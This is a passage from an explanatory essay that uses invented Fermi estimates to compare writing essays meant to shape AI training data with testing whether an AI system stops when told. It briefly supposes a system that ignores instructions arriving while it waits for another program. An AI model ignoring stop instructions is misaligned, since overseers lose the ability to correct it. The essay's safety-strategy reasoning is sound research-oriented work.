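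### Why a neglected idea may still be worthless

As *S* approaches zero, *p* / *S* grows without limit. An idea with a one-in-a-billion chance of working and one dollar behind it would score 10⁻⁹, five times the likely route's score. Anyone could get an even higher score by inventing an idea that nobody has spent anything on.

This is a fault in the formula, which applies only once spending has passed *x*. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent money on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for making and distributing billions of doses. Cotton-Barratt describes a similar exception, in which a project combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with a large routine task, so finishing it can't cost less than the routine task. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study of contributors to scientific fields that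 found logarithmic growth in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones.

A simple fix is to add the cost of a first serious attempt, *s*, to the denominator, giving *p* / (*S* + *s*), so that an idea can't score well only because it is neglected. If *s* is $1 million, the one-in-a-billion idea's score falls to 10⁻¹⁵, too low to consider. The score of the route with a *p* of 0.002 falls to 10⁻⁹, still five times that of the likely route.

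*S* is also easy to underestimate. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* advises counting everything that goes towards a problem, including spare-time work and a fraction of any work that helps by accident. For the option of writing hopeful essays for web crawlers to find, *S* should include the work of researchers who train models on millions of documents about well-behaved AI, because they are pursuing the same route. Counting only the few people who write such essays would make the option look more neglected than it is.

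Extra effort may not improve the likely route's chance of success. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) observes that a middling chance of a very good future may combine some chance that such a future is almost impossible with some chance that it is very easy to reach. The same could be true of a route to safe AI. If a *p* of 0.2 means a 20% chance that careful training will succeed regardless of extra effort and an 80% chance that it never will, another billion dollars would change nothing. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) makes the related point that the less certain people are about how much work a problem needs, the less likely their own work is to make the difference between failing and solving it.

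### Preparing for more than one future

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applies this reasoning to the company's own research. It distinguishes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so it should not be built. Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenario because it expected extra work to matter most there. It also made finding out which scenario is real a top priority, since in the pessimistic one its job would be to warn everyone else.

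In this portfolio, unlike a portfolio of shares, preparing for one AI scenario can make another worse. Building powerful models to study them makes sense if alignment is manageable, but brings the danger closer if alignment is impossible. Anthropic also sells the models it studies, which gives it a commercial reason to favour scenarios in which building them is wise.

OpenAI has given a different argument for variety. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the field needs "uncorrelated work", which would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as AI advances. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute.

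For a second route, *p* should be the chance that it succeeds and the others fail, which depends on how the routes are correlated. Suppose the main route has a 50% chance of succeeding and a second route has a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the second route adds 5 percentage points to the overall chance of success. It adds nothing if it works only when the main route does, and the full 10 points if it works only when the main route fails. Both of her options depend on developers being able to train good behaviour, so neither does especially well by this standard.

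### The essays and the test in numbers

She can now do the same calculation for both options. All the inputs in the next two tables are invented, and readers can substitute their own. Because the stakes cancel, the tables give only the change in the probability of safe AI.

| Essay option | Invented input | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's crawler collects the essays | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The developer's filters keep them | 0.5 | 0.25 |
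| Her share of the influence of all such writing | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The influence persists until it matters | 0.1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The influence of all such writing decides the outcome | 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Adjustment for the sign | 0.5 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

| Test option | Invented input | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer would use a sound result | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The test finds a fault that others would have missed | 0.05 | 0.005 |
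| Correcting that fault decides the outcome | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Adjustment for the sign | 0.8 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The essays raise the chance of safe AI by about one in eight billion, and the test raises it by one in 25 million, which is 320 times as much.

The 0.01 in the essay table is the chance that all the writing that might teach a model to stop when told, taken together, makes the difference between catastrophe and safety. She gets a millionth of the credit, assuming that influence is proportional to her share of that writing. The 10⁻⁵ in the test table is for a single fault and has to include the chance that the correction lasts long enough to matter. The 0.05 accounts for crowding, since a developer with more testers of its own will miss fewer faults.

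The sign adjustments equal 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the chance that any effect is in the right direction. That chance is 75% for the essays and 90% for the test.

Kosonen's spending figures give a rough check. At her cautious rate, the test would be worth $4 million of ordinary AI safety spending and the essays $12,500. Using the higher risk estimate of 5%, the test would be worth $80,000 and the essays $250. A newcomer's month is very unlikely to be worth $4 million, so either the cautious rate is too low or the table overstates the test's value, most probably because its figure of 10⁻⁵ is too high.

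### What would reverse the order

Even if someone who favours the essays raised the chances of collection, keeping and persistence in the first table to 1, and was certain of the sign, the essays would reach only 10⁻⁸, a quarter of the figure for the test. To reverse the order, she would need a different value for one of the other two inputs.

If all the other inputs stay the same, her share would have to be above

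10⁻⁶ × 320 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴

or about one part in 3,000. On the earlier figures from the experiments with synthetic documents, her twenty essays have a share of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ if a text's proportion of the data matters, and 8 × 10⁻⁵ if only its amount does. Even the higher figure is four times too low, so she would have to write 80 essays of the same length. On the lower one, she would have to write 24,000.

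Researchers could look for evidence of a larger share by training models on small numbers of human essays, at realistic proportions and with many random seeds, and measuring how the effect grows with the number of essays. They might find that a few unusual documents influence a model far more than their length suggests. Estimates of which training documents affected a particular answer could also be evidence of this if they repeatedly identified individual essays.

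A promise from a developer would be stronger evidence and easier to get. Suppose a developer agreed to put her essays in a special collection of documents about well-behaved AI and to train its next model on that collection. The essays would then be certain to be collected and kept, so the share she needs would fall to 8 × 10⁻⁵. If all the documents counted equally, twenty essays would reach that share in any collection of fewer than 250,000 documents. The essays would still add little if the developer could have used synthetic documents that worked just as well.

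The ranking would also reverse if the test's 10⁻⁵ were really below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That could happen if a system has thousands of similar faults and correcting one leaves the rest. She can guard against this by looking for a general cause instead of reporting one failed task. For example, the system might ignore any instruction that arrives while it waits for another program.

### Her skill, her costs and what she might learn

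The estimates in the tables don't account for her particular skills. If she has never tested software, her chance of finding a fault that others missed might be 0.005 instead of 0.05, which reduces the test's advantage from 320 to 32. If she also writes unusually well, her essays might count for ten times as much, which reduces the advantage to about three. Skill can therefore matter a great deal, but it would reverse the comparison on its own only if she were both a poor tester and an extraordinary writer.

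Skill also affects which test she should choose. OpenAI points out that laboratories have the advantage in research that needs access to their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but not in many other useful kinds of research. She is unlikely to run thousands of automated checks better than a developer's staff. But if she is a nurse, she may know how people interrupt a task in a busy ward, which the staff may never have seen.

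Some people can also improve the chance that a developer uses their results. OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers to apply for a safety fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027, with safety evaluation among its priority areas. Someone on such a programme presumably has a better chance of being heard than the 0.1 in the table. She can't complete the fellowship in a month, but she could ask a fellow to check her test or pass on her report.

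If one option takes less time or money, she should compare the options per hour or per dollar. A month has about 160 working hours, so the essays would have to take half an hour in total to match the test's value per hour. She should also count any fees for using the system, lost pay, and the harm her test might do if she ran it on a system people were relying on.

Learning can justify spending a little time on an option that looks worse. Suppose she uses two of her twenty working days to write two sample essays and ask developers whether they would include her work in a training collection. If nobody is interested, she has lost a tenth of the test, which is worth 4 × 10⁻⁹. If a developer offers her a place for all twenty essays among 25,000 documents, a full month of writing would be worth 4 × 10⁻⁷, ten times as much as the test, provided the essays taught the model something that the developer's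 own documents would not. With *c* as the chance of that offer, and 18 days left in either case, the inquiry is worth making if

0.9 × [*c* × 4 × 10⁻⁷ + (1 − *c*) × 4 × 10⁻⁸] > 4 × 10⁻⁸

which is true when *c* is above about 1.2%. An email without sample essays would cost ten minutes and need a far smaller chance. None of this would help if she meant to write the essays whatever the answer, since information has value for a choice only when it might change it.

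She may also find failures hard to interpret. In the model in Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, someone divides a fixed amount of effort between new approaches and ones already under way. A failure might mean the approach was bad or the problem is hard, and the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. If her first test finds nothing, the system may be sound or the test may be too easy, so she could try a different kind of interruption before giving up. If a developer ignores her first email about the essays, she could ask another developer before concluding that none would want them.

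### When to drop a chain and when to pursue it

To judge any long chain, she needs a range for how much it would change the probability in a month, and another for the best alternative she could carry out. Both ranges should account for her skill and costs. She can then go through these steps in order and stop at the first that applies.

1. If she can't name the links, or has no evidence that the effect would be good on balance, she should drop the chain. Large stakes are no reason to keep it.
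2. If the direction has some support but even her most hopeful estimate is below her most cautious estimate for the alternative, she should use the chain only as a tie-breaker. For example, if she has to choose between two equally good ways of publishing her test report, she can pick the one that lets crawlers copy its description of a system that stopped when told. She should keep the test tasks themselves offline, since a model trained on them might learn to pass without becoming any safer.
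3. If the two ranges overlap, and a quick and harmless inquiry could change her choice, the chain is worth a cheap trial. She should decide beforehand how long to spend and which result would make her stop.
4. If the chain still looks better than the alternative after a trial, and she knows who has to act at each important link, it deserves real effort. She should set a date to check whether those people have acted, and go back to the alternative if they haven't.

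If the ranges overlap and she can't learn more with the resources she has, she should choose the option with the higher central estimate, after allowing for the tendency of uncertain options to look better than they are.

With the invented figures, the essays reach the third step. Her most optimistic estimate of the share, 8 × 10⁻⁵, would make them worth 10⁻⁸. If the chance that one corrected fault decides the outcome were a tenth of the figure in the table, the test would be worth 4 × 10⁻⁹. The ranges overlap, so she has reason to email a few developers about the essays on the first morning. She can start work on the test that afternoon and change her plan only if a developer makes her an offer.
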